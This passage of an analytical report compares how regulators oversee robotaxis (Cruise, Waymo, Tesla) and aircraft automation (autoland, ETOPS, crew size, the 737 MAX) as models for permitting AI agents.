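- San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video clearly. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it.
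- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, got a phone call that left out the dragging. It received the video on 19 October, with written answers that still did not mention it.
- Reporters saw a clip that stopped before the Cruise hit her.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operation on 24 October, effective immediately. It complained that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and said that executives had fixated on correcting news stories that wrongly said Cruise's car had caused the accident. It called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive" and "nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

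It is hard to say how much the crash and Cruise's disclosure of it each contributed to the suspension. Several facts point to the disclosure. The police held the human driver most at fault. Two months earlier, the DMV had responded to a run of dangerous incidents by negotiating. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but the firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators and was not asked to assess whether the cars were safe. The dragging was a serious fault in its own right, and led Cruise to recall all 950 of its driving systems. The DMV says it discovered the fault and the omission together, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

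The crash alone might well have led to a suspension, but Cruise's disclosure of it better explains why the company found it so hard to recover. Cruise had a software fix within about a month. However, a regulator relies heavily on a company's own logs, videos and explanations to judge whether a fix works, and the DMV now had reason to doubt Cruise's.

The suspension applied only to driverless operation in California, where Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Within days, Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxis. No regulator had ordered Cruise to close, but it never regained its driverless permit. GM kept using the technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise.

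### California's narrower powers

Before California changed its rules on 28 April 2026, the DMV had acted formally against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. The new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, territory, types of road, speed or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

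The rules also make granting permission more gradual. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one, and the company must prepare a safety case. Like Waymo's first 74,000 driverless miles, 50,000 miles are far too few to show that a car is safe, so the minimum mainly keeps out companies that are plainly not ready.

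### Waymo's freeways

On 18 May, less than three weeks after the rules changed, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide while it worked on the problem. It brought them back gradually from late July.

The corrections did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, Rivers reports, a Waymo on another freeway tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

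On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered both driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, where California had no authority. It continued testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway operation in California, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Sataua reports.

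By the end of November Waymo had also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One dealt with closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars using freeways, which it had done before filing the notice. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had no fix for this yet, but it continued its city service.

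Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, so they add nothing to its crash statistics, which show far fewer injuries than human drivers cause but exclude freeways. This sort of fault could be hard to see even in a record that included freeways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a closed lane on one trip in 10,000 and drives into it half the time. The car would avoid this error on 99.995% of trips, but people working in a closed lane would still face a one in two chance that an approaching car would drive in.

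When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car misreads a layout, others are likely to misread it too, as the three cars on Route 101 suggest. Copies of an AI agent can share a fault in the same way. When the incidents recurred after a supposed correction, the DMV also had evidence of whether Waymo could fix the fault.

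MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that to expand, robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people. But a car could meet that standard on average and still lose access to freeways, because the DMV was judging how it behaved around road works.

Waymo kept most of its business partly because nobody was hurt, and perhaps because it paused the rides elsewhere without waiting for an order. The DMV's new powers probably helped too. Under the old rules, the DMV could formally only leave the permits alone, suspend them or revoke them, and it is hard to shut down such a large service over incidents that injured no one. Being able to close only the freeways made it easier for the DMV to act before a crash. It may also make companies more candid, since they have less reason to play down a fault if they expect to lose one type of road rather than their whole service.

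## Tesla: from driver assistance to unsupervised taxis

Tesla took the route that Google abandoned after its 2013 trial. It sold supervised automation to ordinary drivers, improved the software with data from their cars, and then began removing the supervisor. Waymo thinks this is a mistake, and in August 2026 it called the idea of turning driver assistance into self-driving a "false summit". In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) interpreted this as criticism of Tesla. By then Tesla had been giving some rides in Texas with no employee aboard for seven months. Tesla's route led to driverless taxis, but it took more than ten years, and the resulting service looks a lot like Waymo's.

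### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update for cars that people already owned. It kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, mainly on highways. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road, but for years the car checked the driver's attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which is a poor test of where the driver is looking.

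The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it finished in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. Uber's safety driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

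In December 2023, while the investigation was still running, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It updated their software remotely to make warnings more prominent and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Tesla issued the recall despite disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA soon opened a second investigation, this one into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy.

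Uber, Cruise and Waymo all took cars off some roads, either voluntarily or because they had to, while Tesla only had to remind its drivers more often to pay attention. The difference is probably due in large part to who was formally driving. When a level 2 car crashes, it is easy to blame the driver for not watching, so the feature can stay on sale after many more crashes than it would take to shut down a driverless service. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives a record 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That is a raw count, so it would rise with use even if the software were improving.

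### Full Self-Driving and the forecasts

In October 2016 Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving (FSD), years before its cars could drive themselves. A few owners tried it on city streets in 2020, and all North American buyers could by the end of 2022. FSD handles junctions, traffic lights and lane changes, but it is still level 2, and in 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name.

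Tesla's test fleet consists of cars that its customers have bought and drive. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026), Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in April 2026 that owners had driven nearly 10 billion miles using FSD, and that Tesla used the data to monitor safety across the fleet. That is about 500 times the distance that Waymo's cars had driven themselves by September 2020. Over those distances, a situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about twice for Waymo and about a thousand times for Tesla. This gives Tesla a large advantage in finding rare situations and training its software to handle them.

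It did not make Tesla's forecasts accurate. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said for years that supervision was about to end.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis probably available to half the US population by the end of the year | Small services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with Tesla staff in the cars |
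| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027 | Pending |

Elluswamy made the last of these forecasts and Musk made the others. Tesla was selling FSD the whole time, so these missed forecasts were partly advertising rather than neutral estimates.

### Why supervised miles are weak evidence

Tesla's crash rates under supervision look excellent. In the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, compared with one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it (Fortune, 2026).

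Part of this gap reflects where people use the system. They tend to turn it on for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and turn it off when the road looks difficult. Tesla now reports highway and other driving separately. The federal data it uses for the national average aren't split this way, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars. It considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct. Leaving out crashes in which the driver or the system switched FSD off shortly before impact would make FSD look safer, but Tesla counts them, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

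But even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the software and the driver together. Suppose the software on its own would crash at a rate *r*, and the driver prevents a fraction *c* of those crashes. The supervised crash rate is then

*s* = *r*(1 − *c*), so *r* = *s* / (1 − *c*)

Tesla reports a supervised crash rate, *s*, of one crash per 6.36 million miles, but a driverless car crashes at rate *r*. Nobody outside Tesla has a good estimate of *c*, so our estimate of *r* depends almost entirely on what we assume about the driver.

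| Share of crashes the driver prevents | Implied driverless record |
|---|---|
| 50% | One crash per 3.2 million miles |
| 90% | One per 636,000 miles |
| 99% | One per 64,000 miles |

At about 85%, the driverless car would do as well as a Tesla driven by hand, and above that it would do worse. Driving ten times as many supervised miles would make the estimate of *s* more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about *c*.

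The formula is also too simple, because supervision causes some crashes as well as preventing others. A complacent driver may miss a hazard they would have seen while driving by hand. In 111 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, which can't happen with nobody at the wheel. And *c* may fall as the software improves, so the supervised crash rate could stay flat even though the software is better.

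A more useful number would be how often drivers step in and prevent a crash. Waymo estimates this by simulation. Tesla must have an enormous amount of data for doing the same, but it has not published the results. Without them, a record of supervised driving can't show that the software is good enough to do without a driver, although crashes that happen despite the driver can reveal that it is bad.

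### Austin, with and without monitors

Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Each carried a safety monitor, an employee who sat beside the empty driver's seat and could stop the car. A month later, the service had ten cars and had driven no unsupervised miles, according to Fortune (2025).

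On 22 January 2026 Tesla began giving rides with no monitor aboard, at first in only some cars. Teslarati describes people who travelled to Austin for an unsupervised ride and struggled to get one. In July, *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* (吴, 2026) reported that the service had few accidents but also fewer and fewer cars. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, when *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described the change. By then Tesla had also started driverless rides in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

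Mileage then rose quickly. Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July and one million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Between those dates, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put the fleet at roughly two dozen cars. These figures conflict, because two dozen cars would each have had to cover about 600 miles a day, an average of 25 mph around the clock. Either the fleet was considerably larger than it appeared to outsiders, or Tesla's total includes driving that they were not counting.

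### What 380,000 miles can show

When Tesla announced the July figure, Elluswamy told investors that the cars had had "zero notable incidents", Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports. By the rule of three, zero incidents in 380,000 miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 / 380,000, or about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

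Whether 7.9 is high depends on what Tesla means by "notable", which it did not define. The table below uses Waymo's human benchmark rates for its own cities. Waymo reports 357 fewer airbag crashes than expected, an 82% reduction, which implies a human rate of about 1.6 per million miles.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
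| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Any airbag deployment | 1.6 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.08 | 92% |

If "notable" meant an injury, human drivers would have had about a 25% chance of matching Tesla's record. Live in the Future, a blog that ran the same kind of test with a lower benchmark, got 35%. If "notable" meant a serious injury, human drivers would almost certainly have matched the record. The July record shows that the cars weren't dreadful, but it could not show that they were as safe as people, let alone safer. Elluswamy's conclusion that cameras alone are enough for safe driving needs much more evidence than this.

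Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 22 January to 18 October and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written brief, gives the distance as 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) and says human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes over that distance. If nine is right, the chance of human drivers having none is about one in 8,000. Taken at face value, these figures are good evidence that Tesla's robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do.

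There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about this claim. First, the brief covers California, where Tesla's cars still carry safety drivers. Tesla had reported nearly two million unsupervised miles through September, so the rest of the 3.1 million could be very fast growth in October or could be supervised driving. Second, there is a dispute over whether anyone was injured.

### The critics and the federal crash reports

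Critics have used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA to argue that Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, mostly with monitors aboard. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. Electrek, writing about an earlier set of nine crashes, estimated that human drivers crash about every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included, and pointed out that the robotaxis did worse even with an employee aboard to prevent crashes.

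The comparison is unfair to Tesla because its reports include very minor crashes. Fortune notes a 4 mph collision with a truck and a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which hardly any human driver would report. It is fairer to compare Tesla with other companies that report under the same order. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts more than 2,700 crash reports filed since 2021 by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo alone had driven 271 million driverless miles by June, so the two companies together have filed at most about ten reports per million miles. Motorhead finds 24 crashes in Tesla's nearly two million driverless miles through September, or about 12 per million. This is only a rough check, because the reporting rules have changed since 2021 and the cities differ, but it doesn't suggest that Tesla's cars crash far more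 often than Waymo's and Zoox's.

The robotaxis have crashed less often per mile as they have driven more. They had nine driverless crashes in the first half-million miles or so, about one per 50,000 miles, and 15 in the next million and a half, about one per 100,000. Motorhead also argues that they are getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. With so few crashes, the improvement could be luck, but the figures don't show that the robotaxis are getting worse.

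The critics have a stronger case on disclosure. In February, Tesla was redacting the description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. Tesla also took five months to add to one report that somebody had gone to hospital. Elluswamy replied in July that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", but that does not cover everything in the reports. Motorhead lists five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the robotaxi and was at fault. Two happened before the cars went driverless, and the other three may have happened after Elluswamy spoke.

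The sources also disagree about injuries. Motorhead says that one of the driverless crashes in August or September put somebody in hospital, whereas Tesla's safety report lists no injuries up to mid-October. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in September and may explain part of the difference. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, and the four in the driverless service happened at about 5 mph or less. Tesla's count of zero could be correct if the injury crash Motorhead describes happened in one of those tests.

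With no injury crashes in two million miles, the upper bound on the rate is 1.5 per million miles. A single crash raises it to about 2.4, not far below the rate of 2.9 that Tesla's report implies for human drivers.

### December 2026

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether the total included supervised miles. If it did not, driverless mileage had grown by about 19% a week since July, which would fit Elluswamy's forecast that month of continued double-digit weekly growth. Tesla has apparently been much better at predicting how fast an existing service will grow than when it can start a new one. A crowd-sourced tracker puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

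Nearly all the growth has been in Texas and Florida, which place fewer restrictions on driverless cars. In the Bay Area, the cars still need safety drivers. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's DMV the data it requires for anything above level 2. It also describes small service areas in most cities, with low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. Tesla had set out to build a car that could drive anywhere, but it removed the supervisor by restricting the operational design domain, much as Waymo did in Phoenix.

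Tesla also kept remote workers who, unlike Waymo's, can take the controls and drive. In four of the five crashes on Motorhead's list, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the remote driver took over. By Wendling's joystick test, that points to level 3, although Motorhead does not go so far as to say that it disqualifies Tesla from level 4. Either way, "unsupervised" means only that nobody in the car is supervising it, and people elsewhere still do some of the driving.

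Drivers must still supervise privately owned Teslas. Under the plan for 2027, owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates. Since 2016, Musk had promised FSD buyers much more than this, a car they could sleep in on the way to any destination. Owners of cars with an older computer, HW3, may not get even the limited version. At its October earnings call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading those cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

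Musk said on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to customers that month. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, had already objected that buyers would not be able to use them. The practical difficulty is that owners have no wheel or pedals to move a Cybercab if it gets stuck. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do this is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

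## Aircraft autopilots: more automation, pilots still aboard

Waymo and Tesla took the driver out of their cars within a few years of starting a taxi service. An airliner first landed automatically with passengers aboard in 1965, yet every large airliner still has two pilots. Automation did replace other crew members in the cockpit, which once held as many as five people.

### Early autopilots and automatic landing

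The inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser near Paris in 1914, flying with his hands off the controls while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. In 1933 an autopilot helped Wiley Post fly round the world alone. Early autopilots mainly held an aircraft level and on course, which spared the pilot a tiring job. If one failed at cruising height, the pilot usually had time to notice and recover.

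Landing leaves much less time, and fog prompted the push to automate it. Fog could close Heathrow for days, and British European Airways (BEA), based there, had several accidents while landing in poor visibility. A British government unit set up in 1945–46 developed the technology, and BEA introduced it in stages on its Trident jets. At first the autopilot controlled only the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. The pilot, who could see the runway, steered and stood ready to disconnect the autopilot. Engineers then automated the throttle and, as the radio beams from the ground became more accurate, the steering.

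The Trident made its first fully automatic landing in March 1964 and its first with passengers on 10 June 1965. Regulators did not clear it to land in very thick fog until 1972, and they extended the permission to still lower visibility in 1975. About ten years therefore passed between the first automatic landing with passengers and permission to land in the conditions the system was developed for.

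Regulators sort low-visibility landings into categories. These are typical modern limits, though the figures have varied between countries and over time.

| Category | Height by which pilots must see the runway or its lights | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 m |
| II | 100 feet | 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or no limit | 175 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or no limit | 50 m |
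| IIIC | No limit | No limit |

The categories work like an operational design domain. The aircraft, the airport's equipment and the crew must all qualify, and autoland also has wind limits, such as a 25-knot crosswind for the Boeing 747-400. Pilots mostly use autoland in calm fog and land by hand in gusty weather, so autoland and the pilots each cover conditions that the other handles badly.

### Fail-operational systems

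An aircraft on a normal approach is about 2,000 feet from touchdown when it is 100 feet up. If a small course correction takes ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers about 3,000 feet while making it. A pilot who takes over at 100 feet therefore can't correct the course in time and may have to climb away and try again.

A fail-passive autopilot disconnects when it fails, without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilot takes over. A fail-operational autopilot can still complete the landing after a component fails. Brown and Gurney, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, describe the long-standing international view that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility required a fail-operational system. They add that experience and better equipment had since led to worldwide interest in allowing simpler, fail-passive autopilots.

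The Trident had three autopilot channels working at once. If one disagreed with the other two, they outvoted it and disconnected it. Suppose, using an invented number, that each channel has a probability *q* = 1/10,000 of failing during a landing. There are three possible pairs of channels, so the probability that at least two fail is about

3*q*² = 3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

Three mediocre channels can therefore make a very reliable system, but only if they fail independently. Three copies of the same faulty software would give the same wrong answer.

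### The one-in-a-billion standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, limits how often an aircraft system may fail based on how bad the result would be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety, gives these limits.

| Severity | Typical result | Highest acceptable rate, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
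| Major | Much more work, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally between them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each. The standard therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft, and it is not a forecast of the accident rate.

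Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of the parts and how the parts combine, because nobody could verify it by flying. By the rule of three, a flight test would need three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

The FAA doesn't rely on this calculation alone. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent. A favourable calculation also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Nobody can test every state of complex software, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process that looks for errors in the requirements, design and code. This process must be stricter when the possible result of an error is worse.

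An aircraft can meet this standard and still need pilots, because its maker may count on the crew to deal with some failures. The FAA lists crew procedures among the principles of fail-safe design. As with Tesla's supervised crash rate, the good record is the result of the machine and the person working together.

### From five people to two

A long-range airliner of the 1940s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Clear voice radio let pilots talk to the ground themselves, and navigation equipment replaced the navigator. Automatic monitoring of the engines and other systems took over most of the flight engineer's work. These changes removed the specialists but left two people able to fly the aircraft.

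Airliner crews grew before they shrank. According to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), most American airliners had one pilot in 1931, and two became normal from 1933. In 1948, after a series of accidents, a new rule required a flight engineer on every airliner above 80,000 pounds. The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge crew size by workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967, but some airlines kept a third crew member in the 737 for years under agreements with their pilots.

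In August 1980, the FAA approved a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. President Reagan appointed a three-person task force in March 1981, after a deal that averted a pilots' walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). The task force had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new jets.

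Airlines had been flying jets with both crew sizes since the mid-1960s, so the task force could compare their records. It analysed 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980 and found that the crew had contributed to 74.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
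| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the 747, which had a crew of three. Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour, partly because they flew shorter trips. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

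The task force also found some evidence in favour of a third crew member. Three-person crews reported near-collisions in which they saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, and in 37% of these the third person saw it first. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. But those reports were voluntary and unverified, and the task force gave them little weight.

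McLucas and colleagues concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and potentially the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Their data included only 74 crew-related accidents, which may have been too few to reveal a modest difference in safety between crew sizes. But they also had data from more than 19 million departures by two-person crews. Nobody has comparable evidence for large airliners with one pilot, because airlines don't fly them that way.

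### ETOPS: permission tied to a measured rate

Aviation's clearest example of a permission that depends on a measured failure rate involves engines rather than autopilots. For decades, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. In 1985, the FAA began letting airlines exceed that limit with certain aircraft under a programme called ETOPS (Federal Register, 2003).

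Airlines wanted to use twin-engine aircraft on long routes because they burned less fuel. On 1 February 1985, TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a 120-minute diversion limit. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, the 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft on the same route, and TWA spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to make it eligible. Later guidance allowed longer diversions, and FAA's *AC 120-42B* lists policies for 138 minutes in 1994 and 207 in 2000.

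The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the current thresholds for the average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months across the world fleet of that aircraft and engine. The last column is a simple estimate of the danger the thresholds are meant to control.

| Longest permitted diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Estimated chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
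|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in a billion |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 in a billion |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 in a billion, for a 330-minute diversion |

If each engine shuts down at a rate *r* per hour, the chance that one of the two does so in a given hour is about 2*r*. The chance that the other then stops during a diversion of *T* hours is about *rT*, so the chance of losing both is

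2*r* × *rT* = 2*r*²*T*

Halving the shutdown rate cuts the estimated risk of both engines failing to a quarter, so regulators can approve much longer diversions for a fleet while that risk still falls. At the 330-minute limit, which the FAA approved for some Boeing 777s in 2011, the estimated risk is close to one in a billion. This estimate assumes that the engines fail independently, so it would be far too low if contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake affected both.

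A fleet normally needs at least 250,000 engine hours before it can qualify on its record. At the 180-minute threshold, that means about five shutdowns, but a fleet with exactly five could plausibly have a true rate of twice the threshold. The FAA therefore looks beyond the average and requires the maker to list every shutdown and its circumstances, generally to fix the causes if the rate is too high, and to fly a test diversion with one engine off and other serious faults.

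A manufacturer can also qualify a new aircraft for ETOPS without first building a service record over years on easier routes. Under this process, called Early ETOPS, it must analyse past problems and complete an expensive test programme, which includes long engine tests and flights with maximum-length diversions on one engine. Boeing used an early version of the process for the 777 in 1995.

After approval, the fleet's rate must still stay at or below set levels, according to a rule reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations.

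Engine shutdowns suit this kind of rule because they are easy to count and happen often enough to measure, and a single one rarely hurts anybody. A similar rule for AI agents would need a failure with the same properties, such as an error that a reliable automated check catches before it does damage.

### Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched off the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

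One of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall, despite repeated warnings. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

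The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft level by holding a normal attitude and engine power. French investigators found that neither copilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Automation had left the people who had to take over with too little practice, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

The Boeing 737 MAX had almost the opposite problem, because its automation kept acting when it should have stopped. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply into the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.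 The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight and correct it within seconds, though it had left MCAS out of their manuals. It therefore rated such an activation as "major", so the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe did not apply. Relying on pilots as supervisors in this way lowered the reliability required of the software from one failure in a billion hours to one in 100,000.

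Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA's grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once per event. It also limited the push so that pilots could always overcome it.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have considered two ways to reduce the cockpit crew further. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested outside the cockpit. Under single-pilot operations, the aircraft would carry only one pilot.

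The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both, using surveys, workshops and simulator experiments. EASA reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that leaving one pilot alone in the cruise was as safe as having two. It named five main concerns:

- detecting that the pilot has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess of someone who has just woken up and may have to take over
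- the loss of a second person to cross-check decisions
- physiological needs, such as going to the toilet

Several of these have little to do with how well the autopilot flies. They come from having only one person to supervise it.

Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, called the report a "change of heart", although EASA said it had expected the result. EASA left the idea open for the longer term, if a "smart cockpit" could reduce workload and monitor the pilot's alertness. It wants makers to prove the technology first in normal two-pilot flights, where the second pilot would supervise it as a safety driver supervises a self-driving car.

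Pilots' unions object to both proposals. ALPA argues that two people sitting side by side coordinate through gestures as well as speech, catch each other's errors and can take over if one falls ill. Its *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a study by the FAA and NASA in which pilots flying alone made more errors, dropped tasks and used checklists less. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, says that resting one pilot during the cruise is a way to stretch the limits on working hours. The International Transport Workers' Federation has joined the pilots' campaign, and its *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

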